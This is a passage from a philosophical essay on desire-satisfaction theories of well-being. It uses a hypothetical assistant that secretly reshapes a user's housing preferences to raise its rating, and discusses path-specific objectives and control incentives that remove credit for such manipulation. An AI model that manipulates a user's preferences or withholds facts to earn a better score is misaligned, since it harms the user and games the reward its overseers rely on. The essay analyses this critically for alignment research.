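The paper's own solution is to weight satisfied desires by how fitting they are. Satisfying a desire for something good adds a lot to a person's well-being, while satisfying a desire for something bad adds little. People who leave the machine want everything that occurs, including every injustice, so many of their desires are satisfied, but they don't have much well-being. The paper acknowledges that this gives up pure subjectivism, the view that a person's own attitudes settle what is good for them. It keeps the departure small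 by letting fittingness vary between individuals, so that it is fitting for a dog to want dog food but not for its owner.

We can work out how much this would help Mara. Suppose satisfying her wish to live by the sea counts in full, and satisfying her new wish to live in the inland town counts for a fraction *f* of that. Plan A has a 0.4 probability of satisfying the first wish, and Plan B has a 0.9 probability of satisfying the second. Plan A is better only if 0.4 is greater than 0.9*f*, so *f* must be below about 0.44. Living inland would have to be less than half as desirable for her as living by the sea. That may be true of a town where she has no work and no friends, but it is unlikely to be true of most places where someone could settle. If it were true, the objection to Plan B would be that she ends up in a bad town.

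### Parfit's addictive drug

Desire-fulfilment theories face a problem even when nobody loses a desire. Parfit imagines telling a person that he is about to make her life go better by injecting her with an addictive drug. She will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if she doesn't fulfil it within an hour. She will always have plenty of the drug, and the injections have no pleasant or unpleasant effects. The rest of her day will go on as before.

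Theories that Parfit calls summative give each of a person's fulfilled desires a positive number and each unfulfilled one a negative number, according to its strength, and then add these up. Suppose that her wish not to be an addict counts for 100, and that each morning's craving counts for 10. By the eleventh morning, the cravings she has fulfilled outweigh the wish that Parfit thwarted. Her total keeps rising for as long as she lives, so a summative theory implies that he has done her a favour. Parfit finds this implausible, and he is surely right. In *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, Hemmerich (2023) raises a related difficulty, arguing that these theories need a principle for combining desires and that trivially satisfied desires pose a problem for them.

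We can't dismiss the cravings just because she would rather not have them. Parfit shows that if unwanted desires didn't count, great pain would not be bad for anyone. People in great pain want very strongly not to be in that state, but they would also prefer not to have this desire, since they wouldn't have it if they weren't in pain.

His own remedy is to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict was against a life of daily injections beforehand and will regret it afterwards. A global theory counts only this preference, which already takes her morning cravings into account, so it implies that the injection was bad for her.

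Parfit's remedy works for the drug because the addict's global preference stays the same. In his words, the better alternative is the one the person would globally prefer "whichever way his actual life went". Where to live is also a global matter, so the remedy seems to give Mara the defence she needs, but Plan B reverses her global preference and leaves her with no regrets. Her case is closer to that of a drug that also made its user glad to be an addict. There would then be two opposed preferences for the global theory to account for.

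Parfit gives a gentler example of opposed preferences. He can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and whichever he chooses, he will never regret it. If only his preferences in the life he actually leads counted, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. So Parfit also counts the preferences he would have had if he had chosen differently, and compares their strength. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed in, reading *King Lear* gives him a better evening.

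This is a sensible rule for a man deciding how to spend an evening, when nobody is trying to affect how glad he will be. It is less safe when the assistant uses it. If the assistant can make Mara very glad to live inland, and she would have been only fairly glad to live by the sea, the rule favours Plan B. The better the assistant is at reshaping her, the more strongly the rule favours Plan B.

Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, also argues that subjectivists can look beyond the attitudes people end up with. He focuses on people who have adapted to oppression. Many subjectivists assess such people's well-being by asking what they would want under ideal conditions, such as full autonomy. Lemaire thinks this is a mistake. He argues that the most natural version of subjectivism can explain, without idealization, why these people's well-being should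 not be restricted to getting what they have adapted to want. If he is right, someone who values only what people themselves care about does not have to accept that a rating of 10 settles how well Mara's life is going. Her original wish can also count, but we still need to know how much it counts once she has lost it.

### Whether a lost desire still counts

Some desires apply only for as long as the person has them. If I plan on Monday to eat curry on Friday, I probably want the curry only if I still fancy it then. Philosophers call such a desire conditional on its own persistence. If I have gone off curry by Friday and eat soup, nothing has gone wrong, even judged by what I wanted on Monday.

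Other desires don't depend on the person continuing to have them. A man who wants to keep a promise to his brother usually wants to keep it even if he stops caring about it. If he promised money, for instance, he may give it to a solicitor now as a precaution.

Mara's wish could be conditional or unconditional. We could find out by asking her, before the assistant does anything, whether she would want to be living by the sea in five years if she had stopped caring about it by then. She may well say there would be no point. In that case, her wish is conditional, and a successful Plan B neither satisfies nor frustrates it, much as a bet on a race is void if the race is cancelled. If she wants her children to grow up by the sea however her own feelings change, her wish is unconditional, and Plan B frustrates it.

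But making a wish conditional doesn't give anyone permission to tamper with the condition. Suppose a woman's will leaves her house to her nephew if he outlives her. If he dies first, the executors follow the will by giving the house to someone else, even if a cousin murdered him to get it. The cousin committed a crime but did not breach the will. Similarly, if Mara's wish was conditional, Plan B did not frustrate it, but she may still have been wronged in some way that a list of her frustrated desires would not show.

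One view of well-being treats every desire as if it had this condition. *The Desire Machine* attributes to the philosopher Chris Heathwood the suggestion that something does not benefit a person if it happens only when the person does not desire it. This is sensible for the former would-be astronaut, who gains nothing from being offered a seat on a rocket at fifty. But it also implies that once Plan B had worked, a flat by the sea would be worth nothing to Mara, and her old wish would give her no grounds for complaint. Her only loss would be the time she spent wanting the sea and not having it, so the main objection to a slow Plan B would be that a faster one is better.

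Parfit, however, argues that on the Success Theory a person's desire can affect how well his life went even when he no longer exists to have it. He imagines being an exile who tried hard to bring up his children well and can never learn what became of them. Their lives go badly, partly because of mistakes he made as their parent. On the Success Theory this is bad for him, since one of his strongest desires was to be a successful parent. He then supposes that their lives go badly only after he has died. He argues that if it made no difference that he would never know, it can't make a difference that he is dead.

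Not every defender of the Success Theory agrees with Parfit about the dead, and even if he is right, his exile's case differs from Mara's. The exile died still wanting to have been a good parent, and nothing he wanted later conflicts with that. Mara is alive and wants the opposite of what she used to want, so honouring her old wish would mean putting it ahead of her present one. The exile's case shows at most that a desire can matter when nobody has it any longer, not that it matters more than the desire that replaced it.

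### Antifrustrationism

Some philosophers would deny that Mara gains anything from her new desire. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues that having a satisfied preference and having no preference at all are equally good, other things being equal, a view he calls antifrustrationism. He was asking how good or bad a world is, assuming that this depends only on the preferences in it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing suffering, quotes the central idea on its web page *Antifrustrationism*: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

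On a simple scale, a satisfied preference scores 0, an absent preference also scores 0, and a frustrated one scores −1. This scale handles Parfit's drug example well. The addict gains nothing by satisfying her morning cravings, however many there are, while her frustrated wish not to be an addict counts against the injection.

Plan B still scores better than Plan A on this scale, even though the scale gives no credit for what made Plan B attractive, which was giving Mara a new preference and satisfying it. Plan B also removes a frustrated preference, which changes −1 to 0, just as satisfying it would. Plan A leaves her frustrated 60% of the time, so its expected score is −0.6. Plan B leaves her frustrated 10% of the time, so its expected score is −0.1. The assistant needn't even make her like the inland town. It could do equally well by erasing her wish for the sea and putting nothing in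 its place.

These figures assume that a preference stops being frustrated when the person loses it. If Mara's original preference still counts as frustrated while she lives inland, Plan B scores −1 and Plan A scores higher. Antifrustrationism gives scores for satisfied, frustrated and absent preferences, but we still have to decide which of these a lost preference is, as we did with the burnt bill and the forgiven debt.

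Antifrustrationism does help Mara if she also wishes that nobody would interfere with what she wants. If frustrating this wish counts for *k*, on a scale where frustrating her wish for the sea counts for 1, then Plan B scores −0.1 − *k*, and Plan A is better when *k* is more than 0.5. On Fehige's view, new satisfied preferences are worth nothing, so the assistant cannot make up for the interference by creating enough of them, as it could on a theory that gives credit for them. It could still try to remove her wish against interference too.

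The Center on Long-Term Risk lists eight works that argue against the view. One reason to doubt the view is that it makes a life without any preferences as good as a life full of satisfied ones. *The Desire Machine* treats it as obvious that someone with no desires would be better off gaining some, and most people would probably agree.

### Rescoring the coast case

We can keep the numbers from the developers' rating but apply them to Mara's original desire, so that an outcome scores 10 if she lives by the sea and 2 if she doesn't. Plan A still gets 5.2. Plan B gets 2, because it leaves her inland whether or not it changes her mind.

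Judged by her later desire, Plan B again scores 9.2 and Plan A again scores 5.2, because Plan A doesn't change what she wants.

The score could also be a weighted average over the two desires. If the original desire has weight *w* and the later one has weight 1 − *w*, then Plan B gets 2*w* + 9.2(1 − *w*), which is 9.2 − 7.2*w*. This is less than Plan A's 5.2 only if *w* is greater than about 0.56, so Plan B still scores higher when the two desires have equal weight. Parfit mentions that a theory which counts past desires might weight them by how long the person had them, though he suspects that this is a weakness in the theory. If Mara has wanted the sea for 20 years and would go on to enjoy the inland town for 40, her original desire gets a third of the weight.

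| Which of Mara's desires count | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original desire | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Only the later desire | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Both, with equal weight | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Both, weighted by 20 years and 40 years | 5.2 | 6.8 |

The facts about flats, jobs and persuasion are the same in every row, so the ranking depends on which desires count and how much. Direction of fit can't settle that, because it is the same for both desires. Suppose Plan B has worked, and somebody now moves Mara to the coast to satisfy her original desire. She now lives on the coast but wants to live inland. By the first premise of the defender's argument, the world is at fault, and by the second, anyone who undertakes to satisfy her desire must move her back to the hills.

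The defender could add that only the desires Mara has when the assistant starts work count. This gives the right verdict on Plan B, but it is a new premise, and it gives bad results in other cases. For example, after the truthful flood warning, Mara loses interest in the coast and stays where she is. This outcome scores 2 by her original desire and 10 by her later one, the same as Plan B when it succeeds. Because both scores match, no choice of *w* can rank one outcome above the other. We could discount her original desire in the flood case because she had it only while she believed the streets were dry. But then we would be judging the assistant by what it let her know, which is a different test from whether it changed the world or changed her.

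## Acting on the world and acting on the person

The flood warning and Mara's request for help both count against a simple ban on changing the person, but a defender of the ban could say it only needs a better account of what acting on a person is. Secretly working on Mara seems different from finding her a flat, and the difference seems to have something to do with where the AI acts. Plan B is a poor test of this because it combines flattery, slanted stories and hidden listings.

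### Five versions of Plan B

Suppose the assistant uses one method at a time, and each method ends with Mara living inland and preferring it:

- The secret drug: it slips something into her tea, and she wakes up preferring the hills.
- The slanted feed: without telling her, it fills her news feed with stories that make the coast look worse than it is.
- The chosen facts: it tells her openly about the drawbacks of the coast. Everything it tells her is true, but it picks the facts that favour staying.
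- The requested help: she has decided to stay and asks for help in coming to like the town. It suggests a choir and some evening walks, and she knows why.
- The bathing lake: it persuades the council to build a lake for swimming. She goes there all summer and loses her taste for the sea.

Most people would probably condemn the drug and the feed but accept the requested help. The chosen facts and the lake are harder to judge.

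One way to apply the ban is to look at the first thing the assistant alters. The drug alters Mara's body, but the feed alters a screen and the lake alters a field, so this test would wrongly count the slanted feed as acting on the world. Another way is to look at what has changed by the time Mara's wants match her life. She has changed in all five cases, so the ban would cover the requested help as well as the drug.

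We could take a position in between and say that the assistant acts on Mara when it works through her mind. This covers the feed, but it also covers the lake, which doesn't change her preferences until she has swum in it and enjoyed it. The lake is also hard to classify because, if part of what she wanted from the sea was a swim after work, it gives her that part and makes her care less about the rest.

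### Wants about oneself

A person is part of the world, so some desires can be satisfied only if the person who has them changes. If a smoker only wants to smoke less, clearing the cigarettes out of his house might be enough. If he wants to be rid of the craving, removing the cigarettes won't satisfy that desire, but a treatment that ends the craving will.

The requested help is similar. Mara wants the sea, and she also wants to stop wanting it. She had the second desire before the assistant did anything, and the choir and the walks satisfy it by removing her desire for the sea. A strict ban on acting on the person would also rule out whole kinds of product. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot.

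The ban could exempt changes the person already wants. That would allow the requested help and forbid the drug, but it would also forbid the flood warning, because Mara had no wish to lose interest in the coast. Whether an action is allowed would also then depend mostly on what she wants to happen to her, rather than on whether the assistant acts on her or on the world.

The flood warning needs a different exception, for wants that change only because a belief changed. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to treat this as a change in the person's underlying reward function, their term for what determines how someone evaluates outcomes. They similarly doubt that the reward function has changed when someone no longer wants breakfast because they have just eaten it. But they warn that if beliefs are set aside, a system might gain by making the person's beliefs worse. One remedy they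 mention is to evaluate everything as the person would if their beliefs were correct.

This remedy separates the flood warning from the slanted feed. With correct beliefs, Mara would lose interest in streets that flood, but exaggerated stories about storms wouldn't put her off. The remedy doesn't resolve the case of the selectively chosen facts, because Mara's beliefs there are all true but incomplete. To judge that case, we need to know what she would have thought if she had heard all the facts. Knowing that the assistant was acting on her and not on the housing market doesn't help.

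### Means and side effects

It is better to draw the line by the purpose of the change in Mara than by where the assistant acts. Two assistants could each persuade the council to build the same lake. One works for the council, which rewards it for the number of people who take up swimming. The other works for Mara and is rewarded according to the rating she gives it. In both cases, she loses her taste for the sea.

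Suppose the lake opens but Mara's taste doesn't change. The council's assistant still gets its reward as long as people swim. Mara's assistant gets a 2, because she still wants to live by the sea and doesn't. Changing her preferences was a means to the reward for her assistant but a side effect for the council's. We draw the same distinction about people. The pain a dentist often causes is a side effect, because the dentist would be just as pleased with the filling if it hadn't hurt.

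We can ask what an AI system is doing something *for* without deciding whether it has intentions in the way people do. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out that we can predict, imperfectly, what a chess program will do without knowing how it works, by assuming that it is smart enough to do what helps it win. The same assumption lets us ask whether changing Mara would help her assistant get a higher rating.

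### Drawing the coast case as a diagram

Researchers make this question precise with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect variables without forming a loop. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Decision variables represent the AI system's choices, and utility variables represent what it tries to maximize. The other variables describe the system's surroundings, including people. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the system knows that variable's value when it decides. Researchers still use these diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies them to the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows.

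In the coast case, the decision is the assistant's plan and the utility is Mara's rating. The plan can affect the rating along two paths:

- plan → where Mara lives → rating
- plan → Mara's later preferences → rating

The diagram should also include her original preferences. An arrow runs from them to her later preferences, and another runs to the plan, because the assistant knows what she wants when it starts. No arrow runs from the plan back to her original preferences, since nothing the assistant does now can change what she wanted last year.

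*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines an *instrumental control incentive*, which a system has when it can affect its utility through some variable. The variable must be both useful and possible to control. Mara's original preferences would be useful to control, since the assistant would get a better rating if she had always loved the hills, but it can't change what she originally preferred. Similarly, a chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned at once, but it usually can't make this happen.

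The exact definition uses a hypothetical in which only part of the world changes. Carey and colleagues explain this with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. That decision affects test results both directly and through attendance. To isolate the effect through attendance, we can ask what the results would be if the lecture were not put online but attendance changed as though it had been.

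Let *U* be the total utility, *X* a variable and *d* a possible decision. *U*(*X* as under *d*) is the utility the system would get if *X* took the value it would have under *d*, while everything else followed from the system's actual decision. The system has an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, given what the system knows, the expected values of *U*(*X* as under *d*) and *U* differ for every optimal policy.

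For Mara's assistant, the optimal policy is Plan B, with an expected rating of 9.2. If the assistant followed Plan B but Mara had the preferences she would have had under Plan A, she would live inland and want the sea, and the rating would be 2. Because the rating would change, the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on her preferences.

We can often tell whether an incentive is possible without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to a utility. Where Mara lives and what she later prefers both lie on such paths. But the diagram would look the same if persuasion worked 1% of the time instead of 90%, so it can't show how strong an incentive is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that drawing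 the diagram requires knowing what causes what.

### Removing the credit for changing someone

Designers can try to remove an incentive by cutting the path that creates it. Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward from clicks. They propose rewarding it for *predicted* clicks instead, based on a separate model of the user's original opinions. The system still gains by showing people what they like, but changing what they like no longer helps. The model has to predict what the user would click on with those original opinions. If it were trained on data from people halfway through a long session, its predictions could reflect the effects of earlier posts, so they suggest a model that predicts how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

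The general idea is older. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, credits it to Chris Olah and gives the example of an AI that maximises its reward signal but ignores any effect its actions have on the program that computes the reward. This AI has no incentive to rewrite that program.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the idea to systems that act many times. The paper calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Its main example is a user's preferences. There may be no proper ranking of the preferences a person could have, and even if there were, we might not trust the designers to write it down.

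Their method, a *path-specific objective*, scores a plan only by the effects that don't pass through the delicate part. For Mara's assistant, it works like this:

1. Choose a default action, such as leaving her wants alone, and work out what she would prefer later if the assistant took it.
2. Work out where she would live under the plan that the assistant is considering.
3. Score that home by the preferences from the first step.

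If Mara would have gone on wanting the sea, the scores are the same as when we judged the plans by her original desire: 5.2 for Plan A and 2 for Plan B, since her new liking for the hills doesn't count. The two methods give different scores if she might have changed without any help. Suppose there is a 25% chance that she would have come to prefer the inland town anyway. Living inland then scores 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4, whether the assistant runs Plan B or does nothing. Under Plan A, her home matches her default preferences 45% of the time (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25), which gives a score of 5.6. Plan A still scores higher than Plan B, and Plan B never scores higher than doing nothing.

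Unlike a ban on acting on the person, the method can give the assistant partial credit, as the bathing lake shows. This requires Mara's rating to be finer than a choice between 2 and 10. If, with her wants unchanged, she would give 5 to the inland town with a lake, the assistant gets credit for the swimming she already wanted but none for the taste she lost.

| Version of Plan B | What the assistant alters first | Rating if it works | Rating with preferences at their default |
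|---|---|---|---|
| Secret drug | Her body | 10 | 2 |
| Slanted feed | A screen | 10 | 2 |
| Chosen facts | What she hears | 10 | 2 |
| Requested help | Her habits | 10 | 2 |
| Bathing lake | A field | 10 | 5 |

Designers also need a way to estimate the default, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three. The simplest is to freeze the preferences as they are now, which makes sense if they are unlikely to change much. Another is to use a rule for how such preferences usually develop. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under some policy that the designers trust. Whichever they choose, the estimate must not depend on what the system does, or the incentive will return.

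### What happens when the person changes anyway

An AI can hold Mara's preferences fixed in its calculation without holding her to them for life. Farquhar and colleagues show why with a simulated world in which an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects the 10. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates each action as if the person stayed on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

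If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short path. In another run, the agent took a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes barged by accident and then deliberately used the opening. Farquhar and colleagues think we often want agents to adapt like this. If Mara makes friends inland and stops caring about the sea, her assistant should stop sending her listings. But it would also stop if its own blunder had put her off the coast. It has no incentive to make or undo such a blunder.

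Influence that builds up over months is a further difficulty, because early messages can increase reward much later. *MONA* (2025) uses the path criterion to analyse a training method that rewards each action for its immediate results and for an overseer's approval of where it is likely to lead. A system trained this way has a control incentive only over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning system has one over every later state and reward. If developers trained Mara's assistant with this method, its messages today would earn no reward from what she came to prefer by next summer. It could still be rewarded for a message that won immediate approval, so the method would do less to prevent quick flattery than a long campaign.

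### Harm as a side effect

A system with no incentive to change people may still change them. One commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes a site that suggests five posts in a row to a user, who leaves the first time he doesn't click. He has a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post. He has only a 40% chance of clicking on the first panda post, but reading it makes him love pandas, and he then clicks on all the rest. Panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average, and cat posts just under 1. A system that ignores its effect on his opinions applies the 40% to every panda post, so it shows him cats.

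But if the first panda post had a 60% chance of a click, the same system would show him pandas and he would become a panda lover after all. Its objective neither rewards nor penalises that change. A love of pandas is harmless, but Farquhar and colleagues note that the content a user finds most interesting might also happen to radicalise them.

They therefore add that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate thing is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily if you press the right spots, but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. Mara's love of the sea might likewise survive years of random news but give way to a campaign aimed at changing it.

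Their own experiment simulated a case without stability, in which recommendation systems served 10 types of article to 10 types of user, and users were assumed to grow more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives reduced how far preferences drifted during training, without meaningful loss of accuracy and with less than 15% added to the training time. They didn't stop the drift, because when people's interests follow what they see, accurate recommendations change them whether or not the system has an incentive to change them. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing people the same topics.

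Ignoring changes in someone's preferences can even make matters worse. Suppose Mara's assistant could raise its chance of finding a flat from 40% to 45% by bombarding her with alarming messages about rents. The messages would make her decide faster but leave her unable to like living anywhere. With her preferences held at their default, this plan scores 5.6, compared with 5.2 for the ordinary search. Her actual rating would have been 2 wherever she lived, so the original reward would have penalised the plan heavily. Ignoring the change in her preferences removes that penalty, along with any credit for changing her for the better.

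Carroll and colleagues describe a similar failure, adapted from Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. Suppose an assistant scores his life by the preferences he would have had without the assistant's influence. It would push him into poetry, and his later misery would make no difference to the score.

### Preferences that come bundled with other things

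Path-specific scoring also assumes that a system can tell what would have happened if the person's preferences had stayed the same and everything else had changed. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue that it often can't. Their example is a mobile game that matches a new player against a stronger opponent with an expensive weapon. The new player loses, decides the weapon was the reason, and buys it.

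The designers try to stop this by predicting purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons. This works if the choice is between two equally good swords, one of them flashy and expensive. The player learns that swords are useful whichever one the opponent uses, and only the flashy one distorts the ranking. The fix can fail if the flashy weapon is a mace instead. A player who loses to a mace overrates maces but also starts to learn how to use one, so the distorted ranking and the new skill always appear together in the system's data. The system could attribute the purchase to the ranking, which it has to ignore, or to the skill, which it may count, and both explanations fit the data perfectly. If it attributes the purchase to the skill, it keeps matching new players with mace-wielders.

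The same could happen with the slanted feed. If stories that criticize the coast also teach Mara where the best inland footpaths are, the assistant might attribute her contentment to the footpaths and keep sending the stories. In practice, a system with plenty of varied data could distinguish the two influences, but it would have to rely on unusual people, such as a player who buys the mace purely for its looks.

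The researchers who devised the incentive replied that a system without one may still influence people as a side effect. To make this clearer, they changed its name from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive". Armstrong and Gorman answered that the problem is more dangerous than an ordinary side effect, because the system can learn to behave as if manipulating the person were its aim. On the diagram, the preference change in the mace case is a side effect, but the player would find it hard to distinguish from a means.

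Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds the broader concept of an *impact incentive*, a system's tendency to influence something, whether the influence is useful to it or only a side effect. Ruling out all such influence on Mara's tastes would be too strict for her assistant, since moving to the coast would no doubt change some of them too.

### Changes that people want

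In the table of scores, the requested help gets 2, the same as the secret drug. Mara asked for her preferences to change, but the assistant gains nothing by changing them. It gains nothing from the flood warning either, so an assistant that maximises this score has no reason to warn her if doing so takes any effort. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that scoring people by how their preferences would have developed without the AI gives up on helping them improve on that development.

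Designers could make exceptions, such as rewarding the assistant for easing Mara's pining when she asks, while still ignoring its effects on her other preferences. But they would have to decide which parts of her are delicate before they could draw the diagram, and Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical choice. They also note that beliefs and other states of mind are hard to observe. Once a system acts more than once, they add, experiments alone can't identify these path-specific effects, so designers would have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

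*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes that a system should do what it estimates will improve a person's well-being, but only through policies that her meta-preferences allow. These determine how far the system may shift her preferences and beliefs, and whether it may shape what she comes to care about. Mara's assistant could then earn credit for the choir and the evening walks, but it could not use the drug, however content the drug made her. All of these would change her, and the proposal distinguishes them by which changes she is willing to undergo.

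## Adaptive preferences, or wants that shrink to what is available

Mara's wish to live by the sea could also fade without an assistant. After a year of failed job applications, she might decide that the coast was never that nice. Her preference for staying would then be adaptive, since she would have it only because the coast seemed out of reach. Philosophers disagree about whether such preferences should count for less than others. If they should count for less, that might explain what is wrong with the preference Plan B gives Mara. But if adapting is often harmless or even wise, it is harder to object when an assistant brings about the same change.

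### The fox and the Industrial Revolution

The modern debate grew out of *Sour grapes* (1982), an essay by the social theorist Jon Elster. It starts from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and declares that they are sour. Elster uses the fox against utilitarianism, which he treats as the view that we should choose whatever best satisfies people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he couldn't have them, so his indifference seems a poor justification for leaving him without them.

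In a preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Richard Holton divides the objection into two parts. The first is that utilitarianism may give no guidance, because if people's wants adapted without limit, whatever we did would satisfy them. The second is that satisfying an adaptive preference doesn't seem good enough, since the fox would have been better off if someone had given him the grapes.

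Elster illustrates the lack of guidance with farm labourers who prefer the countryside while they live there, but would prefer the city if they moved. If moving back would reverse their preference again, each place is better according to the wants that people have when they live in it. A utilitarian could try to break the tie by measuring how satisfied people are in each place. Elster's answer to this is the Industrial Revolution. Suppose we could score life in Britain like this (the numbers are only an illustration):

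| | By pre-industrial wants | By industrial wants |
|---|---|---|
| Before industrialisation | 10 | 3 |
| After industrialisation | 8 | 7 |
| After further industrialisation | 6 | 9 |

In Elster's example, people's satisfaction falls from 10 to 7 after industrialisation, though they would be miserable if they went back. A utilitarian who compares the two numbers has to conclude that industrialisation was a mistake. Elster finds this unacceptable. People became less satisfied because they stopped limiting their wants to what their old lives offered, and he thinks this made them more autonomous. He argues that a large enough gain in autonomy can outweigh a loss of satisfaction, and that we don't want to solve social problems by "issuing vast doses of tranquillisers".

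Elster admits that this argument has a gap, since people may have been frustrated because their hopes were unrealistic, and a utilitarian could reasonably discount that frustration. He also admits that he can't define an autonomous want and can only list some ways in which wants fail to be autonomous. The lack of a definition matters for Mara because Plan B raises her score by making her want less from the world, as a tranquilliser might, but a sensible decision to stop pining for something she can't have would raise it in the same way.

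### Widows and widowers in Singur

In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, an Indian public health institute surveyed people in Singur, near Calcutta, about their own health. *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949) reports the results. Many of the respondents were widows or widowers. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, none of whom called her health "indifferent".

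The widows were probably not so much healthier. The economist Amartya Sen drew attention to their answers, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum uses them as evidence that people can get used to deprivation. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), Sen describes how families often gave women less food and medical attention than men. He calculates that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's. He argues that people with few prospects protect themselves from disappointment by "cutting desires to shape", so their deprivation hardly shows up in measures of happiness or satisfied desire. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum concludes that some of people's actual preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She proposes a list of central human capabilities that a society should secure for everyone.

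The survey is weaker evidence about the widows' wants than about their complaints, because it asked how healthy they were, not what they wanted. A widow who said she was well may have been comparing herself with other widows, or may have thought it improper to complain, and she may still have wanted a doctor as much as any widower did. An AI developer could misread user ratings in the same way, because a user who expects little may give a high score even though her wants have not changed.

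### Changing oneself instead of the world

The Stoics, philosophers of ancient Greece and Rome, recommended something that looks a lot like what the fox did. Epictetus taught that people who want things outside their control will be disappointed. He also taught that anyone who can give or withhold what we want is our master, so people who want to be free should wish for nothing "which depends on others". Descartes adopted a similar maxim in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), trying to change his desires rather than the order of the world. He observed that nobody is upset about not owning the kingdom of China or not having wings. With enough practice, he thought, we could be equally untroubled about lacking health when ill or freedom when in prison.

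This advice is attractive when it concerns wings and alarming when it concerns prison. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, defends its more moderate forms. People who stop wanting what they can't get avoid disappointment and anxiety. They also avoid the discomfort of the craving itself and the cost of a futile pursuit. Breakey thinks that critics of adaptive preferences often have some other change in mind, and he distinguishes five. In Mara's case they might look like this:

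- Hellenistic adaptation: she sees that longing for the sea is making her unhappy, and she gets over it.
- Sour grapes: she concludes that the coast is a bad place for anyone to live.
- Emotional smearing: she works up scorn for the coast whenever it comes up, but would take a flat there tomorrow.
- Resignation: she still wants the sea, but believes that nothing she does will help or that her wishes don't matter.
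- Moral condemnation: she still wants the sea, but has come to think it selfish to want it.

Breakey argues that resignation explains many of Nussbaum and Sen's examples. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a woman who thought her husband's abuse was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. She put up with the abuse but still hated it, so she had not come to prefer it. A theory based on preferences can therefore account for what is wrong with her situation, provided that somebody finds out what she really wants.

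That can be difficult, because in all five versions Mara might stop mentioning the sea, and an assistant that had only her messages could easily mistake resignation for contentment.

### Three ways to tell the fox from the Stoic

Elster doesn't object to the Stoic advice to deliberately shape one's wants to fit one's possibilities. He calls this character planning and contrasts it with the fox's sour grapes. He thinks sour grapes tends to leave people wanting even less than they could have. It also tends to make them belittle what they can't have, whereas character planning leads them to place more value on what they can have. A man in a less than perfect marriage practices character planning if he learns to appreciate his wife rather than dwelling on the faults of the women who turned him down.

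These are only tendencies, though, and a definition has to cover every case. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three possible definitions in Elster's work and rejects them all:

- **Causal or engineered.** Elster describes sour grapes as a purely causal process, while conscious strategies produce character planning. But if Mara joins a choir to help her settle inland, the choir also causes her wants to change. Character planning is as causal as anything that happens to the fox, unless people who plan their characters somehow escape the laws of nature.
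- **Unconscious or conscious.** The fox's preference changes behind his back, and the Stoic's doesn't. But most wants form unconsciously. Hardly anyone sets out to cultivate a desire for dinner or for sleep, and it would be strange to think less of those desires for that reason.
- **Driven or guided by meta-preferences.** Elster says that drives shape adaptive preferences, while preferences about one's own preferences guide character planning. Colburn's counterexample comes from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be free of such disobedient desires. If she suppresses her reluctance, a meta-preference has guided the change. That meta-preference may itself be adaptive, however, because she lives in a society that offers independent women very little.

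The third definition also fails in the other direction. Colburn imagines someone who is always very hungry and deliberately develops a taste for cheap food so that she can eat more. This is plainly character planning, but an ordinary desire for food guides it. Any theory of autonomy that treats meta-preferences as decisive will have trouble with both cases.

Elster also tentatively suggests a way to detect adaptation without knowing a person's thoughts. When the available options change, a person may become indifferent between two things she used to rank, or begin to rank two things she used to consider equal. But a complete reversal is suspicious, whereas a true Stoic would stop at indifference. In Elster's example, someone who is free would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside, he would rather be a guard than a prisoner, and would even prefer being a guard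 to being free.

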